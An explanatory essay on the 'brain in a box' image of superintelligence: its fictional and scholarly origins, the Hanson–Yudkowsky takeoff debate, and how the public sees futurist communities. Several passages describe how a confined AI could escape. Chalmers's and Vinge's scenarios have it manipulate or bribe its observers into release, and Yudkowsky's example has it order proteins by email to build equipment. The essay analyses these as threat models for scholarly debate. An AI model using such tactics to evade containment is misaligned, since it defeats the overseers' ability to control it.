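# The brain-in-a-box image of superintelligence and how the public sees futurist communities

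## What is the brain-in-a-box image of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all mental work. People who argue about the risks of AI use "brain in a box" to describe one image of it that recurs in films and serious forecasts. In this image, a single mind runs on a computer in a closed room. It has no face or limbs, and all its information about the outside world comes from its makers, perhaps a handful of programmers. Within a month, the program goes from unremarkable to far cleverer than its makers, finds a way out and begins to act on the world.

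The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the version of this image that was common in AI-safety circles a decade or two earlier. In this version, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power, in a world that has not prepared for it. The system then wipes out humanity. That last step is a forecast about the system's goals and needs a separate argument, since someone could accept the rest of the scenario and expect the system to cure diseases instead.

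"Box" can refer to small hardware or to confinement, and an AI system can have either without the other. Byrnes means small hardware. He guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip could train a system as capable as a person. In arguments about safety, "box" more often means confinement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, mentions "AI-boxing" experiments in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

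Neither has much to do with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's similarly named "brain in a vat". *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning* (2015) summarises that thought experiment, in which wires connect a brain to a supercomputer that simulates the whole world for it. The puzzle is whether a brain deceived by a machine in this way could have justified true beliefs.

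### Five parts that can come apart

The image combines five claims about a superintelligence: it is a single mind, it has no body, it is separate from society, a small team made it, and it suddenly becomes very powerful. These claims don't have to go together, and most famous fictional machines fit only some of them.

HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is clearly one mind without a body. The media scholar Luke Goode describes it in *Life, but not as we know it* (2018) as a blinking red light with an eerie disembodied voice. It is less clear whether the enemy in the *Terminator* films is one mind, since Goode calls it a "group mind" descended from a single system, Skynet. Forecasters also differ on whether there would be one superintelligence or several. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for a change that is "abrupt and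 singular" and for one that is "more gradual and multi-polar", with several powerful systems. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that superhuman intelligence can arise only from a network of people and computers, the "global brain", which is not one mind in the ordinary sense.

The film *Ex Machina* keeps the image's lone mind, confinement and single inventor, but gives the mind a body. Ava is an android locked in her inventor's fortress. The claim that intelligence never needed a body is stronger than the claim that a particular machine lacks one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats the stronger claim as a fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She compares the neural networks of the time to a brain in a vat, which takes in data and gives out instructions without moving about in the world.

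Isolation is the part of the image that Chalmers works out most fully. He imagines a "leakproof singularity", in which researchers create AI inside a simulated world and let nothing out until they know that it is safe. But the researchers must observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and observing it lets information out. If the system can talk to them, it can offer cures and riches in return for access. If it cannot talk but has read human texts, it can still model its observers and act in whatever way will get it released. The researchers would therefore also have to block information going in, including quirks in the simulation's design that might hint at a designer. Chalmers concludes that nobody could hold a superintelligence this way, though the method might contain weaker systems for a while. His box is a deliberate precaution, whereas the machine in the popular picture often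 just starts out alone.

Many bodiless machines are not isolated. People talk to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in their kitchens. Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*, starts as a consumer product and eventually joins a large group of other AIs.

Byrnes thinks that researchers may one day discover a new kind of AI, and that a small team might then need between zero and thirty person-years to take it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that supposes millions of person-years for the same gap. The idea of a small team is older than his essay. A reader's reply to *Foom and Doom 1* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that real AI would probably come from a small group and not from a large industry.

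Yudkowsky is also the main source for the sudden rise, which he nicknamed "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining "fast" as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The rise must also be local, meaning that one system pulls far ahead of everything around it. If all AI systems improved quickly together, the rise would be fast but would not fit the image.

The mind in the box could be a copy of a human mind, although the image implies something alien. Such a copy would have no biological body and might run on one machine. Chalmers thinks its human origin matters a good deal, because the copy would probably keep the original person's basic values, while a system designed from scratch might value anything.

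### The terms around the image

The standard definition of superintelligence does not include the brain-in-a-box image. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He deliberately leaves open how it would be built. A machine that outdid every mathematician but had poor social skills would not qualify. Chalmers gives a rougher definition, requiring an intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

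An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which a capable machine improves its own design, and each improvement makes the next easier. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is a mental task, a machine that beats people at every mental task could design a machine better than any that people could make, including itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

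Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", where the machines get faster but not necessarily cleverer. Suppose that human-level AI designers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

with infinitely many doublings inside it. Physics would stop the series somewhere, as Chalmers says, but the stopping point could lie far beyond human speed.

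An intelligence explosion could be gradual, and AI could also improve suddenly without one. Chalmers uses Good's feedback argument but allows decades for each step from human-level AI upwards. Byrnes expects a very sharp rise and says it would not need self-improvement, because the undiscovered kind of AI he has in mind would be that much better.

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to forecast. Writers use the word in several senses. Chalmers distinguishes a loose use, for any runaway technological change with unpredictable results, from a strict use, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He himself uses it for Good's intelligence explosion. Coyne (2014), in *The singularity paradox*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, a future period of change so rapid that "human life will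 be irreversibly transformed". *A World of Views* (2014) uses the word most broadly, for a process that began with human civilisation and now involves many interacting intelligences, without the single mind or sudden rise of the brain-in-a-box image.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence. One technology transhumanists discuss is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Chalmers describes three ways this might be done. A laboratory might freeze a brain, slice it, record every layer and rebuild it as a computer model, destroying the original. Tiny devices might replace the neurons one at a time while the person goes on living. Or a scanner far better than any that existed in 2010 might record the brain without damaging it. Philosophers disagree about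 whether the result would be conscious and, separately, whether it would be the same person.

### Who the futurists are

Futurist communities are organised groups that discuss and promote ideas about radical technological change. They share members, money and vocabulary, so they are easy to lump together.

Transhumanists are the broadest group. The biologist Julian Huxley coined their name in 1957, but the anthropologist Abou Farman, in his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, dates the movement to California in the 1980s. It drew on enthusiasts for space travel and for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The Extropy Institute was its early hub, and the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, followed in 1998. Farman finds that free-market libertarianism dominates the movement, though the sociologist James Hughes and others want a more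 regulated and egalitarian version. He also reports a distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanism, which works on the living body, and "silicon-based" transhumanism, which looks to minds on computers. A carbon-based transhumanist may care a lot about ageing and very little about superintelligence.

Singularitarians expect a singularity and think that people can influence it for the better. Kurzweil, the best known of them, expects it in 2045. He is also a transhumanist. In *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), a blogger complained that reporters therefore treat the two beliefs as one, even though a transhumanist need not expect a singularity.

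The rationalists are a community of blogs and forums, chiefly the site LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately and often worry about AI. In *Book Review*, a piece on Tom Chivers's book about them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says many are utilitarians who favour open borders and large-scale aid to poor countries. Yudkowsky is a link between the rationalists and the singularitarians. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping superintelligence safe. AI-safety research has since grown well beyond the rationalists, and most of its researchers have apparently abandoned the brain-in-a-box image. Byrnes thinks the vast majority rate the old scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". This is one dissenter's impression of his colleagues, not a survey result,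 but it suggests that belonging to these communities is not good evidence that someone holds the brain-in-a-box view.

The sharpest disagreement within all these groups is between people who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with the machines. Yudkowsky once promoted "Friendly AI", a programme for building superintelligence with reliably good values, but now regards it as a failure. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports his position as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), the transhumanist philosopher Max More argued at the same Humanity+ debate that too much caution is also deadly, and the researcher Anders Sandberg thought that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough. Goode observed in 2018 that the hopeful and the fearful both treated superintelligence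 as inevitable. That no longer describes everyone, since Yudkowsky's warning is conditional on someone building it.

### Accuracy, appeal and reputation

People arguing about the image tend to conflate three questions: whether superintelligence would really arrive as a lone mind in a machine, whether people find that image appealing, and whether their reaction to it changes how they judge those who believe the forecast. The image's accuracy doesn't determine its appeal, since an accurate image might repel nearly everyone and a false one might work very well in a film.

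*The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* mixes the question of whether an idea is accurate with the question of whether it appeals to people. It argues that silicon machines can never match human intelligence, but its stated motive is fear that advocates of the singularity will win people over. In *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a LessWrong writer has nearly the opposite worry, that the public is unconcerned about the danger because nobody can picture it. Neither piece tests its guess about how audiences respond.

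People just as easily confuse a belief with those who hold it. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer begins by saying he is astonished by "smart people who believe things I find preposterous", and gives Yudkowsky as an example. io9's *Everything You Need To Know About The Singularity* moves from "Singularity cultists" to a joke about floating purple heads in space within a few lines. Aaronson resists this habit in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he calls it a lazy cop-out to answer the question of whether the singularitarians' ideas are true by repeating that they are weird.

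The image can damage a group's reputation only if people encounter it, connect it with the group, dislike it, and then extend that dislike to the group's members. A group's reputation could also suffer for unrelated reasons, such as its politics.

A framing experiment would directly test how the brain-in-a-box image affects public attitudes. Researchers would randomly show readers wordings, stories or pictures that present superintelligence as either a single sealed mind or a network, then compare how they rate the forecast and the people who make it. Such studies are scarce, so the evidence is indirect. Surveys about mind uploading measure feelings about a copied human rather than a wholly artificial mind. Polls on superintelligence seldom reveal what respondents had in mind. Framing experiments on AI usually vary something other than this image, and surveys of futurist groups count the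 people who joined but don't show what put others off.

Scholars of religion and media study the texts. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world, and follows its spread into *Rolling Stone*, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and US government reports. This is good evidence that the belief has spread, but much weaker evidence of how readers felt about it.

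## Where did the image come from, and how did it spread?

The image came from several sources. The bodiless mind first appeared in fiction. The idea of a sudden rise in intelligence came from a statistician's 1965 paper, and the basement setting appeared decades later in an argument between an economist and an AI theorist.

### Isolated brains and lone computers

Artificial minds in early science fiction looked nothing like a brain in a box. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", is about a large race of humanoid workers who rise up against their masters. Goode counts it as the first science-fiction story of a machine rebellion.

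The isolated brain came from horror fiction, and it was originally human. In Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain* (1942), a doctor keeps a dead millionaire's brain alive in a tank, where it grows powerful enough to control him by telepathy. The novel already has most of the image: a single mind without a body, a private laboratory, and an escape through the keeper. But the brain isn't a machine, and the danger it poses comes from the character of the man it belonged to.

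Philosophers also used the image. Daniel Dennett's *Where Am I?* is a story about a man whose brain sits in a vat, apart from his body. It nearly became a Hollywood film in 1979, but the project collapsed after someone noticed a faintly similar story in a science-fiction magazine from a few years earlier. In 1981 a BBC science documentary staged the main scene, in which Dennett looks at his own brain in a vat on a pedestal. People could easily have seen the disembodied brain on television without connecting it to AI.

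Computers took over the role in the 1960s. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, is about an American defence computer housed inside a mountain. It discovers a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it and uses its control of nuclear missiles to rule the world. Colossus has no body and gains power quickly, but a government built it, and the mountain is meant to protect the machine from people, which is the reverse of an AI box.

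HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), fits the image in two respects, as a bodiless voice on a ship far from Earth. It doesn't fit the sudden rise, because it turns from an assistant into a murderer without becoming noticeably cleverer. Goode finds much the same turning point in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, where a machine becomes self-aware and rebels against the people who made it. In all three films the machine's loyalty changes, whereas the forecast is about its ability. A machine could become vastly more capable without any moment of awakening, but that version doesn't suit films because nothing visible happens.

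### What Good and Vinge added

The idea of a sudden rise comes from I. J. Good, a statistician and former assistant to Alan Turing, who coined the term "intelligence explosion" in his argument about feedback. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) quotes his description of the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", and calls the wording charismatic enough to inspire online "AI Doom" influencers. Good's original sentence adds a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

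Good also contributed to the idea of a single mind, because in his argument one machine, the first, is enough to start everything that follows. But he doesn't claim that it would stay alone, and his definition doesn't require it to be bodiless or isolated from society, so an ultraintelligent robot working in a busy university would qualify.

Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence further back, to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered it in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Grba also argues that science fiction and research have influenced each other. Good's work advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001* supports this.

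Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern meaning. As Yudkowsky tells the story, Vinge wanted to write about a man made more intelligent by a link between his brain and a computer. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the idea, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge came to use "singularity" for the point beyond which he could not imagine the future. The character who led him to the term was therefore an enhanced human, with a body and presumably a social life.

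Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, gives four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only the first resembles a brain in a box, and the second is close to the global brain.

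In the same essay, Vinge does describe isolating the machine, but as a plan that fails. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over what feels like years, the prisoner should be able to come up with helpful advice that happens to lead to release. Chalmers later made a similar argument about the leakproof singularity. Popular versions tend to keep the locked room but leave out the other three routes.

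### The basement

The image of the small team became prominent through a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who was the sceptic. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in 2008, along with later material. Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which builds tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best improvements to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. A few days later he put the same challenge to people who feared that a small team of AI minds, "or even a single mind", might take over the world. Hanson's vivid example shows that the idea of a secret project suddenly overtaking everyone was already under discussion in 2008.

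The full phrase appears in a live debate on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky told the audience that he and his colleagues usually pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". He credited the wording to somebody else, adding, "I love that phrase, so I stole it." *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which a LessWrong reader typed up separately from the recording, includes the same remark seven and a half minutes in.

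Yudkowsky said he did not coin the phrase. He never named the person who did, and it is unclear from his remark whether that person was defending the idea or mocking it. Yudkowsky himself offered the phrase as a fair description of what he expected, and he went on to defend it.

In his account, the basement is where a team of programmers works. The team is much like the hopeful AI projects of the day, and it combines some deep new insights of its own with published research. Eventually it builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The programmers work in seclusion, but nothing in the account involves locking up the AI.

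On the same evening, Yudkowsky said he expected that the first working prototype might run on a two-gigahertz processor, which was ordinary laptop hardware. He also told the audience that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. That policy made his own organisation an obvious candidate for the basement in the joke. The joke lasted at least until Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a meeting with a possible funder, in which Yudkowsky remarks that the work doesn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement".

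Hanson turned the phrase into a criticism within minutes. He compared the scenario to a James Bond villain's island, staffed by minions in matching jumpsuits, and to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a handful of helpers. He said this makes "wonderful fiction", but that lone inventors do not outcompete the rest of the world. He still thought the scenario was likely enough for somebody to work on, and was happy for Yudkowsky to do it.

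Before and after the debate, the audience voted on whether the first groups to reach an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky led 45–40 before the debate and Hanson led 33–32 after it, with many more people undecided. Hanson made little of his win because he thought contrarians usually gain votes at such events. The vote is a rare record of how an audience responded when someone who believed in the image explained it, but these people were guests of a trading firm and also heard the image's best-known critic.

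Both uses continued. In 2013 Hanson summarised his opponent's view as a "small project machine in a basement" that might take over the world in a weekend. In a ruder passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson compares the scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot", complete with a hidden lair and an evil laugh. One commenter on *Hanson debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011*, a LessWrong thread, wrote that the US National Security Agency was no brain in a box in a basement, but that it showed a secretive organisation could get ahead and stay ahead.

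Yudkowsky set out the idea more carefully in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which describes two extremes. In the local one, a single project gets far ahead of a few rivals who share little. In the global one, a great many AIs trade improvements and none can get far ahead alone. He leans towards the local extreme, and says this is why he usually writes about the thing that goes "FOOM" in the singular, but he had come to regard the global one as "not completely unthinkable". He cites Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* to illustrate a rise that even he finds implausibly fast, with five seconds between discovery and superintelligence.

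Writers who summarised the forecast tended to make it starker. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) credits Bostrom "and others" with the view that one person could probably, in principle, write the first self-improving AI on an ordinary computer. The program would read every book ever written and might then set off an intelligence explosion within minutes or days. This summary replaces the small team with one programmer. The paper then disputes the scenario, so its readers saw a version of the image chosen by a critic.

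Byrnes brought the phrase back in 2025 as the subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1*, and LessWrong's podcast of popular posts released a narrated version to an audience that already knew the argument. In all these cases the phrase circulated among people who followed AI forecasting closely, and there is little sign that it reached the general public.

Meanwhile, the idea of an intelligence explosion has become respectable without the image of a brain in a box in a basement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, connect it with the automation of AI research. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which ends with the line "No mind is an island," goes further and argues that the explosion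 is already under way, among people who work with AI and among software agents that copy themselves and collaborate.

### Popular science and its readers

Far more people learned about these ideas through popular science than through the debate. The main books were *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Ray Kurzweil. Geraci groups the books as "Apocalyptic AI", after the religious pattern he finds in them.

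Books like *The Singularity Is Near* carried only part of the brain-in-a-box image. In them, machine intelligence rises very quickly and minds leave their bodies behind. But they describe a future with many minds, in which humans upload themselves and join the machines, the dead return as simulations, and intelligence spreads until it has turned the universe into a thinking computer. Readers would have got the idea of a single hostile mind in a sealed room from somewhere else.

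Novelists used the same ideas less cheerfully. Charles Stross wrote about selfish machines that use uploaded human minds as currency, and Cory Doctorow wrote a murder mystery about uploading, set at Walt Disney World. Geraci thinks such stories made the ideas familiar even when the novelists were not recommending them.

Moravec first wrote about uploading in 1978, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Three decades later the subject was in the mainstream press, with *Rolling Stone* profiling Kurzweil in February 2009 and the *Chicago Tribune* soon quoting the article. The *Rolling Stone* writer did not share Kurzweil's views and interviewed several people who opposed them. The Tribeca Film Festival chose *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions, and the tickets sold out. Kurzweil had also spoken to the US Congress in support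 of a nanotechnology bill. By the time the bill became law in 2003, it included concerns about hyperintelligent machines.

The magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which went to more than 385,000 engineers and other professionals, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Most of its contributors were sceptical, generally accepting that a computer could equal the human brain in principle but thinking this was at least centuries away. Geraci takes the report as proof that the subject had become respectable, and it does show that the editors found it worth an issue. It also means that many engineers first read about the singularity in articles arguing against it.

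Only two of the essays, one by Vinge and one by Hanson, were favourable. Hanson was about to become the leading critic of the sudden, local takeover that Yudkowsky defended. He saw no conflict between that criticism and his support for the singularity, because he expected a singularity that would spread through the whole economy. An engineer who read the issue could have come away believing in the singularity without coming across the brain-in-a-box image.

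Geraci's most striking figure is that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research park in California with money from Google. That is strong demand for a new institution. But the nine-week course covered ten fields, including medicine, energy, law and finance, and AI shared one with robotics. The course also offered contacts with well-known technologists and entrepreneurs. Some applicants must have wanted those contacts more than anything in Kurzweil's books, and Geraci has no data on their motives.

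Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, and 30 percent of those who answered had read at least one of the Apocalyptic AI books. Moravec and Kurzweil were read far more than the other authors. Geraci promoted the survey through robots.net, a website for robot hobbyists, "and elsewhere", so the respondents were people who already visited such sites and chose to respond. People who had read Kurzweil and had opinions about him may have been more likely to respond. Geraci's article gives no sample size, so the margin of error cannot be calculated.

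The survey result doesn't represent the public, most of whom had presumably never visited a robotics website. It also doesn't measure approval, since people read books they disagree with. If the figure is accurate, 70 percent of even this very favourable group had read none of these books.

Geraci's visit to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute is a useful check on the survey. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although Moravec had worked there. Many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction instead.

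### The glowing brain

The most familiar version of the image comes from news coverage. In an essay for *Noema* magazine, the artist and researcher Philipp Schmitt writes that the European and American press often illustrates articles about AI with film characters, such as the Terminator, HAL or Ava from *Ex Machina*. Other illustrations combine a human brain with circuit boards or binary code, usually in blue. The brain floats without a skull or body. To Schmitt, such pictures suggest that intelligence reaches its full potential once it is free of the body and runs "on bits instead of oxygen".

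Like the superintelligence in the brain-in-a-box image, the floating brain is single, bodiless and cut off from everything else. It leaves out the programmers and the sudden rise, since a still picture can hardly show either. The brain is also recognisably human, which makes the pictures closer to *Donovan's Brain* than to Good. This is misleading, because the superintelligence in most forecasts is a machine whose thinking might not resemble a person's at all.

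Schmitt thinks these illustrations are harmful because they draw attention to robot overlords and away from problems such as biased software. He writes from observation and doesn't count how often each kind of picture appears or test how readers interpret it. The style he describes is easy to recognise, but his claim about harm needs separate evidence. The Better Images of AI project, a non-profit collaboration, shares his concern and offers editors a free library of alternatives.

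Goode finds that journalists still refer to *The Terminator* constantly and use Skynet in two opposite ways. In sensational articles, they use it to stand for the danger of advanced AI, while in more sober ones they use it to deride people who have supposedly confused films with reality.

AI researchers' own pictures have moved away from the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who introduced the artificial neuron in 1943, drew theirs by hand in a style that recalled anatomical illustrations. Later researchers drew larger networks, and their diagrams came to look like engineering flowcharts. Schmitt belonged to a laboratory at New York University that was full of such diagrams and had few glowing brains. Most newspaper readers could not have understood the diagrams, which is one reason picture editors kept using the brain.

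## Does the image describe superintelligence accurately?

If the image of superintelligence as a glowing brain or a machine in the basement is wrong, people who judge futurists by it may be blaming them for a forecast that many of them reject. Nobody can check the image directly, because no superintelligence exists yet. But a few writers have argued about it in detail, and by 2026 AI systems were powerful enough for people to see which of those writers' assumptions had held up.

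### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that change could then be very fast. They disagreed about whether a single hand-built AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. A summary in their book puts Hanson's probability of this below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 10 percent. Yudkowsky's real estimate was presumably much higher than 10 percent, since he told the Jane Street audience in 2011 that there was "very strong reason" to expect a local explosion.

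His argument is about feedback. In one of his examples, rival groups run uploaded human minds at ten thousand times human speed. One group finds a way to run them 50 percent faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. At that speed, fifty minutes gives the minds almost a year of thinking, so the group may find a couple more improvements before its rivals have the first. In the ordinary computer industry, the same discovery would be minor news, because someone would still have to build a factory to use it.

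A group's lead grows only if it does a large share of the world's useful research. Otherwise most improvements come from outside, and everybody gets them. Yudkowsky thought AI would favour a single group because the leading projects of the time wrote most of their own code. He also thought that a few deep ideas accounted for most of intelligence. He pointed out that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. An AI would also be able to rewrite its own code and buy or steal more computers. The scenario is famous for its speed, but he wrote in 2008 that a rise lasting two years would support his argument just as well.

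A member of the Jane Street audience asked how a box could take over anything when it would have to deal with stock exchanges and factories that run at human speed. Yudkowsky replied that some laboratories accept DNA sequences by email and send back the proteins in about 72 hours. A machine that had learned to design proteins could use this service to start building its own equipment, though the three-day wait would feel like some 8,000 years to a mind a million times faster than ours. Even in Yudkowsky's scenario, then, the machine relies on outside businesses to start acting in the physical world.

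Hanson answered with examples from the history of technology, especially the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is roughly what the AI in the basement is supposed to do. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. It had the right idea years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead thought Engelbart's inventions had done too little to speed up the work of inventing.

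Hanson also looked at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he counted as the three times growth suddenly became much faster. Early humans completely displaced their closest rivals. Farming spread about half by farmers taking new land and half by neighbours copying or marrying them. The first industrial regions gained an even smaller advantage, because they needed trading partners and others could copy their machines. Hanson took this as a reason to expect the next jump to spread widely too. He admitted that the evidence was weak, and three cases are very few. Yudkowsky thought only the first case resembled the arrival of a new kind of mind.

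*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as one of gradual change, in which gears lead to steam engines and steam engines to railways over decades or centuries. This makes him sound more cautious than he was. He said in 2011 that growth could happen very quickly on a world scale, and that he disputed the idea that it would happen in one place.

In a 1999 essay that he reprinted during the debate, Hanson suggested why the image might tempt futurists even if it is wrong. They tend to imagine self-sufficient things, such as space colonies or a factory that fits in a single device. He thought that people had not yet come to terms with how much they depend on strangers. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead. Yudkowsky objected that the typical computer did its own processing instead of sending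 hard problems to specialised machines elsewhere. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2008, because people now send their hardest questions to AI companies' data centres.

Much of the dispute is about what sort of thing intelligence is. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a particular design that somebody can invent, while Hanson compared it to whatever makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things with no single source. The experiments available at the time didn't show who was right. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could modify itself, but its improvement slowed and stopped. Lenat decided it had too little knowledge, and spent many years adding facts to a successor called Cyc. Hanson thought Eurisko's failure showed that knowledge mattered more than design. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc, with all its knowledge, hadn't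 taken off either.

### The case for a basement in 2025

Byrnes bases his version of the sudden rise on the human brain. People have about 25,000 genes, which must describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with no change in the brain's design. He infers that the method behind human intelligence must be fairly simple and that researchers have not found it. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human writing and will never become superintelligent. He guesses that somebody will find the better method in 5 to 25 years. After that, he expects AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and he can imagine it happening in a single training run.

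Byrnes answers the objection that an industry spending billions would have found such a method if it existed. He says some things are hard to find even when they look simple afterwards. One of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians have not solved despite a million-dollar prize. He says the proof need not be complicated, since many elegant proofs took a lot of work to find.

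Byrnes's scenario includes the small team and sudden rise of the brain-in-a-box image, but the superintelligence he describes is not much like a solitary brain. He compares it to a million fast, telepathic copies of John von Neumann, who would master an unfamiliar subject by spending a day reading about it. His machine therefore ends up as many minds that learn from what people have written.

One reader who replied at length put the chance of a similar scenario at about 3 percent. In it, a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The reader mainly argued that new methods usually work badly at first. A rich company could run a crude version on an enormous cluster of computers, or combine it with language models, well before anyone could run a polished version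 on a gaming chip. The first impressive results would then come from the rich company, and others would have some warning.

Another reply adds that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so a partial copy should be useful too. This is less convincing than it sounds, because someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though the first engineers improved it gradually. The point about money is stronger, because Byrnes's argument requires the early versions to be so unimpressive that nobody with a large data centre bothers with them, and his main evidence for that is his own theory of how the brain works.

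### Heylighen's argument for a network

Hanson and Byrnes disagree about who would build a superintelligence. Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, a reply to Chalmers, argues that no one could build one in isolation.

1. Intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction with a complicated and changing world.
2. A closed system doesn't have that interaction, however fast its processor is.
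3. The system can't make up for this by redesigning itself, because each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last.
4. A network of people, computers and sensors has far more contact with the world than any single machine, so superhuman intelligence should arise there.

He illustrates the third step with square roots. Suppose that the first round of self-improvement brings a gain of 100, and that each later round brings only the square root of the gain before it. The gains are then

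100, 10, 3.16…, 1.77…

and after four rounds nearly all the progress has come from the first. This is a clear picture of how feedback can fizzle out. Each machine really does build a better one, as Good said it would, and there is still no explosion.

But the example assumes diminishing returns and so can't show that they occur. With squares in place of square roots, the second gain would be 10,000. The sequence also goes less far than it seems to, even on its own terms. If the numbers are amounts added, they get closer and closer to 1 and never reach zero, so the machine goes on improving at a steady rate for ever. If they are multiples, the total approaches

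100 × 100^½ × 100^¼ × … = 100² = 10,000

times the starting level, which might be quite enough for a superintelligence. The example also leaves out how long each round takes. A machine that gained a little less each time, but took half as long to do it, could still improve very quickly.

Another difficulty is that the square-root example depends on measuring intelligence with a single number, an approach Heylighen himself has rejected. In a 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked him how one might compare the global brain's intelligence with a person's. Heylighen called the attempt hopeless. He said that a hedgehog and a magpie can each solve problems the other can't, so neither is simply more intelligent, and no single number can rank them.

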